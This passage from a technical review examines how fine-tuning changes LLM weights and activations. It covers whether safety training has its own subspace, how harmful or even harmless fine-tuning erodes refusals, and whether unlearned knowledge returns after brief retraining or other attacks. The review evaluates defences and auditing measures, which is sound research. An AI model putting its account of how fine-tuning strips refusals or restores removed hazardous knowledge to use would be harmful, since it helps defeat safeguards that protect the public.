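To find the cause, Jin and colleagues decomposed the weight matrices and restored parts of an earlier checkpoint. Restoring the singular values while keeping the new singular vectors had almost no effect, but restoring the vectors while keeping the new values had a large effect. In Llama, accuracy under the changed rule recovered as they restored the 768 strongest directions, and again as they restored the weakest 1,024. Restoring the 2,560 strongest directions greatly reduced accuracy under the trained rule.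 The earlier paper also did the reverse, giving the RL model the singular vectors it had at the end of SFT. Llama's accuracy under the changed rule fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, and Qwen's from 19.8% to 19.0%.

Both papers conclude that rotation of the singular vectors drives forgetting and recovery. But fine-tuning changed the singular values by no more than about 0.005, so combining the old vectors with the new values gives almost exactly the old matrix. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the effects of an update disappear when the update is reversed.

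Almost any small update to a weight matrix W will look like a rotation of its singular vectors, so it is also unsurprising that the update appears there. If W is n-by-n, the update has n² entries when written in the basis of W's singular vectors. To first order, only the n diagonal entries change the singular values, and the rest rotate the vectors. An update with no special relation to W would put about 1/n of its energy on the diagonal, or 0.02% when n is 4,096.

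Restoring only some of the directions is more informative because it can locate an effect. But the results are hard to interpret, because the old and new singular vectors need not be perpendicular. If two directions have swapped ranks, restoring only the first duplicates one direction and removes the other.

### Uniform scaling and matched rotations

He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared instruction tuning, which is SFT on requests and good answers, with distillation, which is SFT on long chains of reasoning written by a stronger model. They divided each singular value of a weight matrix after training by the singular value of the same rank before training. Within each type of matrix, these ratios were almost constant across the largest 90% of singular values and across layers.

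| Base model | Instruction tuning, all matrices | Distillation, all but the attention output matrix | Distillation, attention output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.95–0.97 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.97–0.98 | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.40 |

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights by the same factor at every step, could produce the uniform ratio of 0.9. The growth of the attention output matrix is harder to explain. He and Cao associate it with long reasoning, but their comparison centres on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the growth may come from a shared training recipe.

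Uniform scaling doesn't rotate a subspace, so the angles between W before and after training don't reflect it, but it can dominate a comparison of weight updates. If training shrinks W by 10%, the update contains −0.1W, which has the same singular directions as W. Two models that shrank this way would have similar top-k update subspaces even if they had learned unrelated things. An auditor can avoid this by estimating the scaling factor and removing it before computing the update.

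He and Cao also found that post-training rotates the left and right singular vectors of each matrix in nearly the same way. They call this matched rotation the core of post-training, based on an experiment in which they kept the new left singular vectors but restored the old right ones. The models produced nonsense and scored 0% on every benchmark. When they applied the left vectors' rotation to the right vectors as well, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, returned to 84.5%, compared with 85.1% for the original model.

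Perturbation theory predicts this matching without assuming anything special about post-training. A small update can rotate singular vectors far only where singular values are close, and there it rotates the input and output vectors by nearly the same amount. For example, adding 0.04 to the upper right entry of diag(1, 0.98) rotates the output directions by 31.1° and the input directions by 32.3°. Combining the new output directions with the old input directions then gives a matrix that differs from the original by about 0.54, far more than the update itself, so this mixture would break the model even if training had changed nothing important.

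The signs of singular vectors cause the same problem. Reversing both vectors of a singular pair leaves the matrix unchanged, so software may return either version. If it returns opposite versions for the two checkpoints, combining a left vector from one with a right vector from the other reverses the sign of that part of the matrix. The experiment therefore shows that the left and right vectors need to come from the same decomposition, but not that post-training works by rotation. He and Cao studied only supervised training in their main experiments and left open whether RL has the same effects.

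### Gradients within RL

The direction of RL's updates also depends on how often the algorithm reuses its data. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* considers algorithms that generate a batch of answers and then take several training steps on it. Each step moves the model further from the version that generated the answers. Clipping excludes tokens from the update when their probability has changed too much, and these tokens are not a random sample.

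The paper shows that the variance of the ratio between a token's new and old probability is roughly proportional to (1 − π)², where π is the token's probability when the model wrote the answer. The variance for a token with probability 0.01 is therefore about 98 times that for a token with probability 0.9. The exponent fitted to measurements is 1.90 rather than 2. Unlikely tokens dominate the gradient when training takes few steps per batch, but over many steps clipping removes many of them and likely tokens dominate instead. This explains why one earlier study, which took 16 steps per batch, improved results by training mainly on uncertain tokens, while another, which took 2, did so by limiting the influence of unlikely ones.

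The researchers track the mean principal angle between gradients because clipping can change the gradient's direction as well as its length. Two RL runs on the same prompts could therefore produce different update subspaces if one reused its answers more than the other.

### The LoRA update turns faster under RL

Liu and colleagues found what looks like the opposite of Zhu and colleagues' result. They trained eight Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems. All runs used rank-16 LoRA, with the same prompts, batch size and optimiser settings for SFT and RL. They measured how much the update's subspace after five steps overlapped with its subspace later in training. At small learning rates, the overlap fell much faster under RL than under SFT, but the gap narrowed as the learning rate rose.

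They also tracked how evenly the update's energy is spread over its directions, using a measure that is 16 if all directions are equally strong and 1 if a single direction has all the energy. Under RL, the energy became more concentrated at all four learning rates. Under SFT, it became more evenly spread from about step 25 at intermediate rates, which gave the best results for models that benefited from SFT.

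SFT and RL differ in several ways, so the researchers changed one or two components at a time. Their RL algorithm was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average score (the baseline) from each answer's score.

| Training method | Source of the answers | Subtracts the baseline | Update behaves as under |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference solutions | No | SFT |
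| Rejection sampling | The model's correct answers | No | SFT |
| Rejection sampling with baseline | The model's correct and incorrect answers | Yes | RL |
| GRPO | New answers throughout training | Yes | RL |

The behaviour changed when they added the baseline, not when the model began to learn from its own answers or to generate new ones during training. Suppose a model writes four answers and only one is correct. Without a baseline, the answers have weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so training imitates the correct one. The baseline subtracts the average score of 0.25, so the weights become 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which add up to zero. Whatever the four answers have in common, such as their format, then largely cancels, and training acts on the differences between them.

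Liu and colleagues analyse this in a simplified model with two answers per prompt. Let ρₐ be the correlation between the answers along directions the model already uses, and let ρₒ be the correlation along directions that are newly useful for the task. Subtracting the baseline keeps (1 − ρₐ²)/2 of the error energy for the shared part and (1 − ρₐρₒ)/2 for the part in which the answers differ. If ρₐ is 0.8 and ρₒ is −0.5, these shares are 18% and 70%. Because the shared part keeps pulling the update in the same direction, reducing it gives differences between batches more influence, and the subspace turns faster.

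Faster rotation is therefore partly a sign of noise. The overlap counts all 16 directions equally, including weak ones that may reflect little more than the latest batch. Rotation may still help RL. The researchers designed an optimiser that strengthens movement outside the current subspace, and it gave the best average accuracy in six of eight tests. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 42.4% to 47.7%, but the gain is uncertain because the standard errors were 3.3 and 1.9 points.

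The two groups' results are compatible because they describe different matrices. Zhu and colleagues compare W with W + ΔW, while Liu and colleagues compare ΔW at different times in training. For example, if W is diag(1, 0.5) and ΔW changes from a single entry of 0.02 in the upper right corner early in training to a single entry of 0.02 in the lower left corner later, the output direction of ΔW turns by 90°. The leading output direction of W + ΔW is only 0.8° from that of W with the early update and 1.5° with the later one. RL can therefore change its update's direction quickly while the pretrained directions hardly move.

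The choice of measure can also hide differences between RL runs. Liu and colleagues cite work in which RL updates for different tasks were nearly orthogonal, while SFT updates had cosines far from zero. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that RL runs on different data tend to change the same positions. Both findings can be true because a list of changed positions omits the sign and size of each change.

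### Small rotations and large changes in behaviour

A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its strongest directions barely rotate. The Qwen3-14B comparison suggests this, because RL matched SFT's performance in mathematics with much less rotation. The SFT experiment behind Jin and colleagues' table of small angles is a clearer example. Between checkpoints 100 and 1,200, accuracy under the trained card rule rose from 25% to 76% and accuracy under the changed rule fell from 16% to 5%, while the 384 strongest input directions turned by less than 1°.

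They repeated the training while removing the component along the strongest singular directions from every gradient. This is stricter than penalizing rotation during training, and it reduced the measured angle for the top 256 directions from 0.84° to zero. The model still reached 76% under the trained rule, and it reached 8% instead of 5% under the changed rule, or 18 correct hands instead of 11. Nearly all the learning and most of the forgetting therefore happened without measurable rotation of those directions.

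RL can also damage a model badly. In another run, Jin and colleagues applied 400 steps of GRPO to Qwen-2.5-7B without SFT first. The model's score on a safety benchmark fell from 74.5 to 6.5, while its score on a mathematics competition hardly changed. Its score on graduate-level science questions also halved, so some of the safety loss may reflect a general breakdown in the model's answers. Jin and colleagues report no angles for this run. If it rotated the weights as little as the RL runs that Zhu and colleagues measured, an auditor who ranked checkpoints by rotation would have placed this one among the last to inspect.

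## Whether safety training has a subspace of its own

If safety training changed a model along directions that other training does not change, developers could protect those directions and fine-tune everything else freely. Several defences are based on this idea. *Safe LoRA* (2024) subtracts the weights of a model's base version from those of its chat version. In layers where a LoRA update has little in common with this difference, the method replaces the update with the update's projection onto the difference. SaLoRA (2025), as Ponkshe and colleagues describe it, keeps updates orthogonal to the model's existing safety features.

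In a paper at ICLR 2026, Ponkshe and colleagues tested the assumption behind such defences on five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5. They concluded that safety has no linear subspace of its own.

### Projecting updates into and out of the alignment subspace

For each weight matrix, they defined the alignment subspace as the span of the alignment update's strongest output directions, varying the share of directions kept from 1% to 99%. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. They added only the part of each fine-tuning update inside the alignment subspace to the aligned model and tested the result. One control used singular directions drawn at random from the alignment update, and another used the strongest directions of a random matrix. They measured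 mathematical performance with GSM8K and had another model grade the answers to 500 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

The energy that the projection kept grew in proportion to the number of directions and was the same for alignment directions as for random ones, so neither kind of fine-tuning concentrated on the directions that alignment had changed most. But the alignment directions had more effect on behaviour. In Llama 2 7B, the full harmful update raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. The part of the update inside the strongest quarter of the alignment directions raised it to 2.34, compared with 1.91 for the part inside a random quarter of the directions.

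The table, calculated from the paper's scores, shows how much of fine-tuning's full effect remained with a quarter of the directions. The random directions come from the random matrix.

| Model | Mathematics, random | Mathematics, alignment | Harmfulness, random | Harmfulness, alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 21% | 43% | 19% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 18% | 27% | 4% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% | 0% | 12% | 32% |
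| Llama 3.2 1B | 17% | 35% | 20% | 39% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30% | 40% | 10% | 36% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions amplify useful and harmful training equally, so they reflect a general sensitivity to updates. This holds for the two smallest models. In the three larger ones, the alignment directions beat random ones by 20 to 30 percentage points for harmfulness but by at most 10 for mathematics. The mathematics figures are noisy, because full fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 7 to 11 points in these models and the sampling error is about one point. Even so, these results don't support calling the amplification equal in the larger models.

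The second experiment tried to remove harmfulness from an update trained on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. In Llama 2 7B, this fine-tuning raised accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. The researchers then deleted the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. They report that harmfulness and accuracy fell at similar rates, and that deleting alignment directions lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones. The evidence for this is in the plots. The paper labels the accompanying tables as projection into the subspace, and their scores rise with the number of directions, as they would if those directions had been kept rather than deleted.

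They also checked whether a general loss of ability or indiscriminate refusal explained the changes in harmfulness in the smaller Qwen models. Neither did, since scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within about a point across all projections, and the models rarely refused harmless requests. Projecting one layer at a time didn't separate safety from mathematics either.

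A larger difficulty is that the alignment update changes much more than safety. It raised GSM8K accuracy from 21% to 47% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and from 5% to 20% in Llama 2 7B, so its strongest directions should matter for mathematics. To address this, the researchers trained two Llama base models for safety, repeated the experiments and reached the same conclusion. But this training didn't make the models very safe. Llama 2's harmfulness fell from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the official chat version, and harmful fine-tuning then raised it only to 3.84. That 0.3-point range leaves little room for subspaces to perform differently.

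### Which updates overlap

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with each other, using their overlap measure MSO. All pairs overlapped more than chance predicts. The mathematics and harmful updates were the closest pair, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the models trained for safety, the mathematics update was closest to the safety update. A version of Llama 3.2 1B trained with DPO gave consistent results.

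The researchers reason that alignment and harmful fine-tuning both change safety, in opposite ways, so a safety subspace should appear in both updates. Overlap ignores sign, but this argument needs only shared directions. The training recipe may explain part of the result, since the mathematics and harmful updates started from the same checkpoint and used the same settings, while the alignment update came from the developers' own training. The recipe explains less in the models that the researchers trained for safety themselves. For comparison, it would be useful to measure the overlap between two harmful updates from different datasets, which would show how close two updates with the same effect normally are.

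The overlap is probably only slightly above chance. If the strongest directions of the mathematics update were mostly inside the alignment subspace, most of the update's energy would be there too, but in the projection experiment that subspace contained no more of the energy than a random subspace did.

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examines whether different safety datasets lead to the same safety-critical weights, and concludes that safety is unlikely to occupy a separable subspace. It suggests that safety is entangled with useful abilities because a model has to recognise that a request is harmful before it can refuse, and recognising what a request means is also a useful ability.

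*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for LoRA. It compared the eight strongest directions of a safety update with those of the model's original weights. The largest inner product between a direction from one set and a direction from the other was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning. But in 4,096 dimensions, two random sets of eight directions would give a largest value of about 0.04, and LoRA's input directions come mostly from its random starting matrix. A LoRA update for mathematics might look just as orthogonal. Comparing updates with the original weights also doesn't show whether safety training avoids the directions that other training uses.

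### What a signed comparison could still find

The mathematics and harmful updates overlap, but they could still change the shared directions in different ways. Let r be a unit output direction that leads to refusals and h a unit input direction that responds to harmful requests. Suppose safety training adds 2rhᵀ to a weight matrix and harmful fine-tuning adds −2rhᵀ. Projecting onto r keeps both updates, and projecting out r removes both. A defence that removed the component along rhᵀ only when its coefficient was negative would block the harmful update but not the safety update.

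Every projection in the study treats r and −r alike. The results are therefore evidence against isolating safety by projection, but they don't show whether a signed comparison can distinguish safe updates from harmful ones. Safe LoRA has the same ambiguity, because an update that lies entirely inside the alignment subspace can strengthen the alignment or undo it.

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the sign of the cosine between two gradients during training, one for the user's task and one that would preserve alignment. The method removes the conflicting component only when the cosine is negative. When a quarter of the training data was harmful, the cosine stayed negative throughout training. Harmfulness stayed low with this method but rose steeply under two other defences.

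Selecting training examples with a signed gradient comparison can lower the risk to safety but doesn't remove it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* ranked harmless examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples, then fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 that matched least. ASR still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random harmless examples. With a second ranking method, the examples with the least conflict raised ASR to between 62% and 71%. These results don't settle how useful signed comparisons are between finished updates, such as the ones Bao and colleagues use to rank checkpoints.

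Developers have continued to build defences on subspaces. *AsFT* (2025) penalises the part of an update that is orthogonal to the alignment direction, while *CSULoRA* (2026) shrinks such parts gradually instead of deleting them. Zhang et al. (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, compared their own subspace defence with AsFT on Llama 2 7B Chat fine-tuned on GSM8K. Their defence had a harmful score of 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for AsFT, and an accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 26.0%. Better safety therefore doesn't always reduce usefulness, but a comparison between two defences can't show that the protected subspace is specific to safety, which would require testing the same defence with a random subspace.

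### Overlapping activations can still be separable

Harmful and harmless requests could produce distinct activations even if updates shared directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether they do. They ran 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections through the aligned model and two fine-tuned versions of it, then compared the main subspaces of the activations at the last generated token. Every pair of subspaces overlapped more than expected by chance. In some cases, a harmful collection overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful collection.

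The two harmful collections differ in form as well as in topic. BeaverTails contains questions and answers, while ToxiGen contains toxic and non-toxic statements about groups of people. More importantly, two sets of activations can span the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. If harmful requests produce values near 3 along some direction and harmless ones produce values near −3, both sets span the same line, but a threshold at zero separates them perfectly.

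The researchers accept that adding or removing a direction can control refusals in a given model, but they dispute that such directions form a stable subspace that encodes only safety. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* also found more than one safety direction. In Llama 3 8B, safety fine-tuning shifted activations along one dominant direction that governed refusals and several weaker ones that represented features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories.

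### Subspaces built from sparse-autoencoder features

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) builds a safety subspace from activations using a sparse autoencoder, whose dictionary directions often correspond to recognisable topics.

1. Run the autoencoder on safe and unsafe answers, and select the dictionary entries whose average strength differs most between them.
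2. Reduce the directions of these entries to 16 perpendicular ones.
3. Use the 16 directions as the starting columns of B in a LoRA adapter, then train on safe answers.

The table gives the share of answers that another model graded as safe. The last column gives results for the versions that the models' own developers trained with instruction tuning and RLHF.

| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Autoencoder start | Developers' version |
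|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.6% | 89.2% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.4% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% | 97.8% |

Part of the gain may come from evasive or confused answers. In one of the paper's examples, the model responds to a question about drug smuggling by asking about the user's favourite superhero. Wang and colleagues count such changes of topic as refusals. The new adapters scored about as well as ordinary LoRA, or better, on general ability.

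The researchers also prove that their method can recover a safety subspace that a simpler method can't. They measure the error as the length of the difference between the projection matrices of the true and recovered subspaces. If the true subspace has r dimensions and the simpler method returns one direction inside it, the error is √(r − 1), or about 3.9 for r = 16, because one direction misses the other r − 1 dimensions. A method that extracted several directions from ordinary activations could also do better, so the proof doesn't show that an autoencoder is necessary. The proof also assumes that only safety-relevant concepts differ between safe and unsafe answers, and Ponkshe and colleagues dispute much of that assumption.

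The angles between the subspaces before and after training suggest that the initial subspace is a helpful starting point, but that safety training doesn't have to stay within it. The subspace of B rotated by 41° to 54° during training, apparently averaged over its 16 angles. The Grassmann distances were 3.3 to 4.0, compared with 6.3 for two orthogonal 16-dimensional subspaces. In Gemma 2 2B, a penalty that kept activations inside the original subspace lowered the share of safe answers from 96.8% to 95.2%.

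The paper reports that this penalty also reduced the rotation to about a quarter of its original size. But all six reduced angles and distances, across three models, equal exactly a quarter of the originals after rounding. Separate measurements are very unlikely to agree so closely, so these values are poor evidence that the penalty preserved the subspace.

Changing the strength of the features gives some evidence that they affect behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B before safety training, multiplying the strength of 50 selected features by 2.5 lowered the toxicity of answers to harmful prompts from 0.42 to 0.28, and weakening the features raised it. The main comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing safety features, because ordinary LoRA starts with B at zero rather than with other dictionary directions. An adapter that started from randomly chosen dictionary directions would show how much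 that choice contributed.

### Safety subspaces in guard models

Guard models flag harmful requests to another model. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless instructions. They built a safety subspace in each from its activations for 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, some repeated. They subtracted each group's mean from its activations, stacked the results with 32 copies of the difference between the two means, each multiplied by five, and kept the 32 strongest directions.

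Only the difference between the means directly separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The other directions mostly describe variation within each group, so a change inside this subspace need not affect safety.

The largest change was in Granite Guardian, which refused 85% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards, when all its answers were ambiguous. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to safety being concentrated in a few fragile directions. But the distance between the group means, the cosine with the original activations and the CKA all fell to exactly 0.00. If fine-tuning had only made harmful and harmless prompts look alike, the cosine with the original activations would probably not be zero. A numerical failure that destroyed the activations would explain all these values.

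The behavioural test was also small, with only 20 prompts. It identified refusals by searching the answers for keywords, although guard models usually return a label such as "unsafe" instead of a refusal. By this test, LlamaGuard refused 5% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 15% after.

The researchers also added a penalty on movement inside the subspace. It weights each direction by the mean squared activation along it and grows when the task and safety gradients conflict, so it does use a signed comparison. With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the prompts. WildGuard is the most informative case because the researchers also measured its attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests.

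| WildGuard | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 9.2% | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Movement inside the subspace | 0 | 17.21 | 17.17 |
| Distance between group means | 11.03 | 7.94 | 8.64 |
| Distance divided by spread | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| CKA with the original | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The amount of movement was about the same with and without the penalty, but ASR was nearly five times lower with it. Hossain and colleagues conclude that auditors should rely on CKA and on the distance divided by spread. But no measure in the table ranks the three models in the same order as ASR. The distance divided by spread even improved slightly after ordinary fine-tuning, while ASR almost doubled.

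### Recognising harm and refusing it

WildGuard still separated harmful from harmless prompts after its decisions had become worse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* finds a similar pattern in general-purpose models and proposes that fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harm intact but disrupts the late layers that turn it into a refusal.

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to refuse every request in a set of harmful prompts, then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless instructions. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 60–86% in Llama and 68–72% in Qwen. It reached 67% in a Llama model aligned with DPO. General ability declined less than safety did, but the difference was much clearer in Qwen, which lost 3 to 5 points on MMLU, than in Llama, which lost 14 to 16.

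Two Fisher matrices, one estimated from 100 refusals and the other from 100 science answers, showed where the model was most sensitive. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science. After harmless fine-tuning, the largest eigenvalue in the last layer's MLP output matrix grew 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science in a model trained on science questions.

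Refusals may look low-dimensional partly because they use similar words, while science answers use more varied ones. Similar wording may also partly explain why *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that gradients from different refusal examples lie in nearly the same small subspace, so that one example can replace a whole batch. Comparing refusals with equally repetitive harmless answers would show how much of the concentration is due to safety.

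The researchers then applied the model's final output matrix to activations from earlier layers, to see which words each layer favoured. Refusal words still gained strength through the middle and late layers of the fine-tuned Llama model, but compliance words gained more. Replacing the last layer's activation with the safe model's restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal.

That figure is weak evidence of where the damage occurred. The last layer's activation almost completely determines the next word, so replacing it would restore the refusal wherever the damage was. The results for earlier layers are better evidence, because the replaced activation must still pass through fine-tuned weights. Those replacements restored less, which suggests that changes in the late layers matter.

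Ten safety examples were also enough to bring the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless instructions, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Without any training, forcing the answer to begin with an apology lowered ASR from 60% to 2% in one version of Llama and from 86% to 35% in another. An apology would push almost any model towards refusal, so the recovery from ten examples is stronger evidence that the ability to refuse had survived. Giving the same ten examples to a base model without safety training would test this.

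If this account is right, an auditor could find that a model's activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones and wrongly conclude that the model still refuses the harmful ones. An auditor who compared weight updates in the late layers would at least be examining the part of the model that changed, but would also need to check the sign of the updates. The ten examples that restore refusals may change the weights along the same directions as the fine-tuning that broke them, but with the opposite sign.

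## What unlearning changes: removal or displacement

Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing without removing its ability to refuse, and unlearning may leave knowledge in place in the same way. A model that no longer answers questions about a virus may have lost the facts, or it may still hold them in a form it no longer uses when answering. In the second case, anyone with the weights could bring the facts back with a little training.

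Ideally, an unlearned model would match one that was never trained on the unwanted text. Training a large model from scratch costs too much, so researchers usually retrain the unlearned model briefly and measure how much of the unwanted material returns. If the model learned that material in fine-tuning, they can also compare the unlearned model with the base model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) made this comparison and found that the unlearned model's activations were about as far from the base model's as the fine-tuned model's were. Unlearning therefore did not simply reverse the fine-tuning. This doesn't prove that the facts survived, because fine-tuning also teaches a model things that unlearning should leave alone.

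### When brief retraining restores what was forgotten

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, mostly studied Yi-6B, which they trained to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained to unlearn mathematics problems. They used three families of methods. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training update, so that the unwanted text becomes less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats that text like the rejected answers in DPO. Random labelling trains the model on random labels. Some variants add a loss term to protect other text.

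After a single unlearning request, one round of training on the forgotten text brought Yi-6B back to within a few percentage points of its original accuracy. The table shows the results for 100 consecutive requests using gradient ascent. Yi-6B's original accuracy was 78.9% on the text to be forgotten and 65.5% on the text to be kept.

| Learning rate | Forgotten text, unlearned | Forgotten text, retrained | Kept text, unlearned | Kept text, retrained |
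|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At the two lower rates, a model that seemed ruined recovered completely. At the highest rate it did not recover, but it had also lost all its other abilities, with GSM8K accuracy falling to zero, so unlearning had destroyed the model rather than removed particular knowledge.

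The retraining itself may be partly responsible for the failed recovery. After only six requests at the highest rate, a variant that protects other text still had 77.0% accuracy on the forgotten text. Retraining on the forgotten text lowered that accuracy to 61.6% and GSM8K accuracy from 37.8% to 7.3%. A failed recovery therefore doesn't show that unlearning erased the knowledge.

The researchers also varied the retraining text, starting from a Yi-6B model whose accuracy on the forgotten text had fallen to zero. The first column gives the ratio of retraining text to forgotten text.

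| Amount | Forgotten text | Kept text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The recovery in the last column is the best evidence of displacement, because unrelated text can't teach the model what it forgot. Part of that recovery is probably this model regaining a general ability to predict text, which it had also lost. Rephrased prompts, a jailbreak, worked examples in the prompt and rounding the weights to four bits all left accuracy at 0.03% or less, so an auditor who tried only these would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

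Xu and colleagues describe forgetting as seemingly irreversible, without a general collapse, in a few models made with a method that changes only the most influential weights. In one Yi-6B model, accuracy on the forgotten text was 37.8% and rose only to 46.9% after retraining on half that amount of kept text. But the fully recoverable model in the table reached only 45.2% with slightly more kept text. A second model recovered less, rising from 27.8% to 31.5% after retraining on as much unrelated text as had been forgotten. The researchers don't report retraining these models on the forgotten text itself, which would be most likely to restore accuracy.

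### The geometry of the two outcomes

To look inside the models, Xu and colleagues ran each version on the same texts and used four tools:

- PCA similarity is the cosine between a layer's first principal component, the direction along which its activations vary most, before and after training.
- PCA shift is the movement of the mean activation along the original model's two strongest components. Its average length over the layers is the PCA distance.
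- CKA compares the two sets of activations as a whole.
- The diagonal of the Fisher matrix shows how sensitive the output is to each weight.

After a single request, PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1. After 100 requests at the two lower rates, the PCA distance was 9.6 and 11.5, and retraining reduced it to 2.1 and 1.4. At the highest rate, it was 133.2 before retraining and 104.6 after. CKA also stayed low, and the output had become less sensitive to the weights. The accuracies before retraining, 9.1% and 0.0%, looked similar, so the PCA distance added information about which model would recover.

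The distance has no threshold that works for every model, because it is in the units of the activations. A Qwen3-14B model with a distance of 40.4 recovered from 48.4% to 77.0%, while a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model with a distance of 1.3 recovered only from 20.6% to 43.6%. An auditor would have to calibrate it on models from the same family whose outcomes are known.

PCA similarity is the k = 1 case of a subspace comparison, except that it keeps the sign of the cosine. That sign is arbitrary, as it is for any singular vector, so a cosine of −1 does not necessarily mean the reversal the paper infers. Because the measure uses only one component, near-equal variances can easily cause a false alarm, and a few outlier coordinates can hide a real change.

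Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tested how well PCA similarity, PCA shift and CKA predict the success of four kinds of attack on unlearned models, across 54 combinations of model, concept and method. For each attack, the best of these measures had a correlation of only 0.34 to 0.43 with its success. They also found that gradient ascent reduced the overlap between Llama-3-8B's answers and the correct ones to zero but hardly changed the model's geometry, according to two of their own measures.

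Those measures need only the unlearned model. The researchers take the activation for a question about, say, Harry Potter and subtract the activation for the same question with the names replaced. They expect these differences to point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject. Their best measure had a correlation of −0.57 with recovery from examples in the prompt, so models with more scattered differences tended to recover less. However, prompting with examples barely worked as an attack on any model, and a related measure of scatter correlated positively with the success of another attack.

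The test meant to validate the idea has a confound. It compares questions about Harry Potter, which repeat the same few names, with questions about invented authors, which name many different people. The differences for the invented-author questions would scatter more even if the model knew every author.

### Strong and weak components

Retraining a model on text it has unlearned can teach it the material again, which looks the same as recovering knowledge that unlearning left in place. To distinguish the two, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, unlearn all of the material, retrain the model on 80% of it, and test on the other 20%, which shares little information with the rest.

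To see what changed, they recorded the MLP outputs of Llama-3.1-8B on text about cyberattacks and found the principal components in each layer. A few components carried most of the variance. Let h₀, h₁ and h₂ be the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. For a component v, the recovery ratio is

(h₁ − h₂)·v / (h₁ − h₀)·v

If unlearning moves the activation along v from 5 to 1 and retraining moves it back to 4.6, retraining has reversed 90% of the change, so the ratio is 0.9. With every method tested, most of the change was along the strongest components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Activations moved little along the weak components, but retraining reversed a smaller share of that movement.

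Change is concentrated in strong components partly because they vary on a larger scale. The paper's theory predicts that unlearning moves each component in proportion to its standard deviation. A component with a standard deviation of 10 would then move ten times as far as one with a standard deviation of 1, but both would move equally relative to their usual variation. After whitening, the change would look evenly spread across components. The recovery ratio doesn't have this problem, but it is noisy for weak components because its denominator is close to zero.

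The theory also predicts the recovery ratio after T steps of retraining:

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the component's variance and c is a constant. When a strong component has recovered by 99%, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered by only 4.5%. The formula relies on a linear approximation and on the assumption that the retraining loss is most sensitive where activations vary most.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). It removes the mean direction and the strongest components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on the weaker components. They combined it with MLP Breaking, which pushes MLP outputs to be perpendicular to their original values, and with CIR, an earlier method that removes strong components from the gradients. The table gives accuracy on the held-out questions after retraining, where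 guessing would give about 25%.

| Method | Cyberattacks | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
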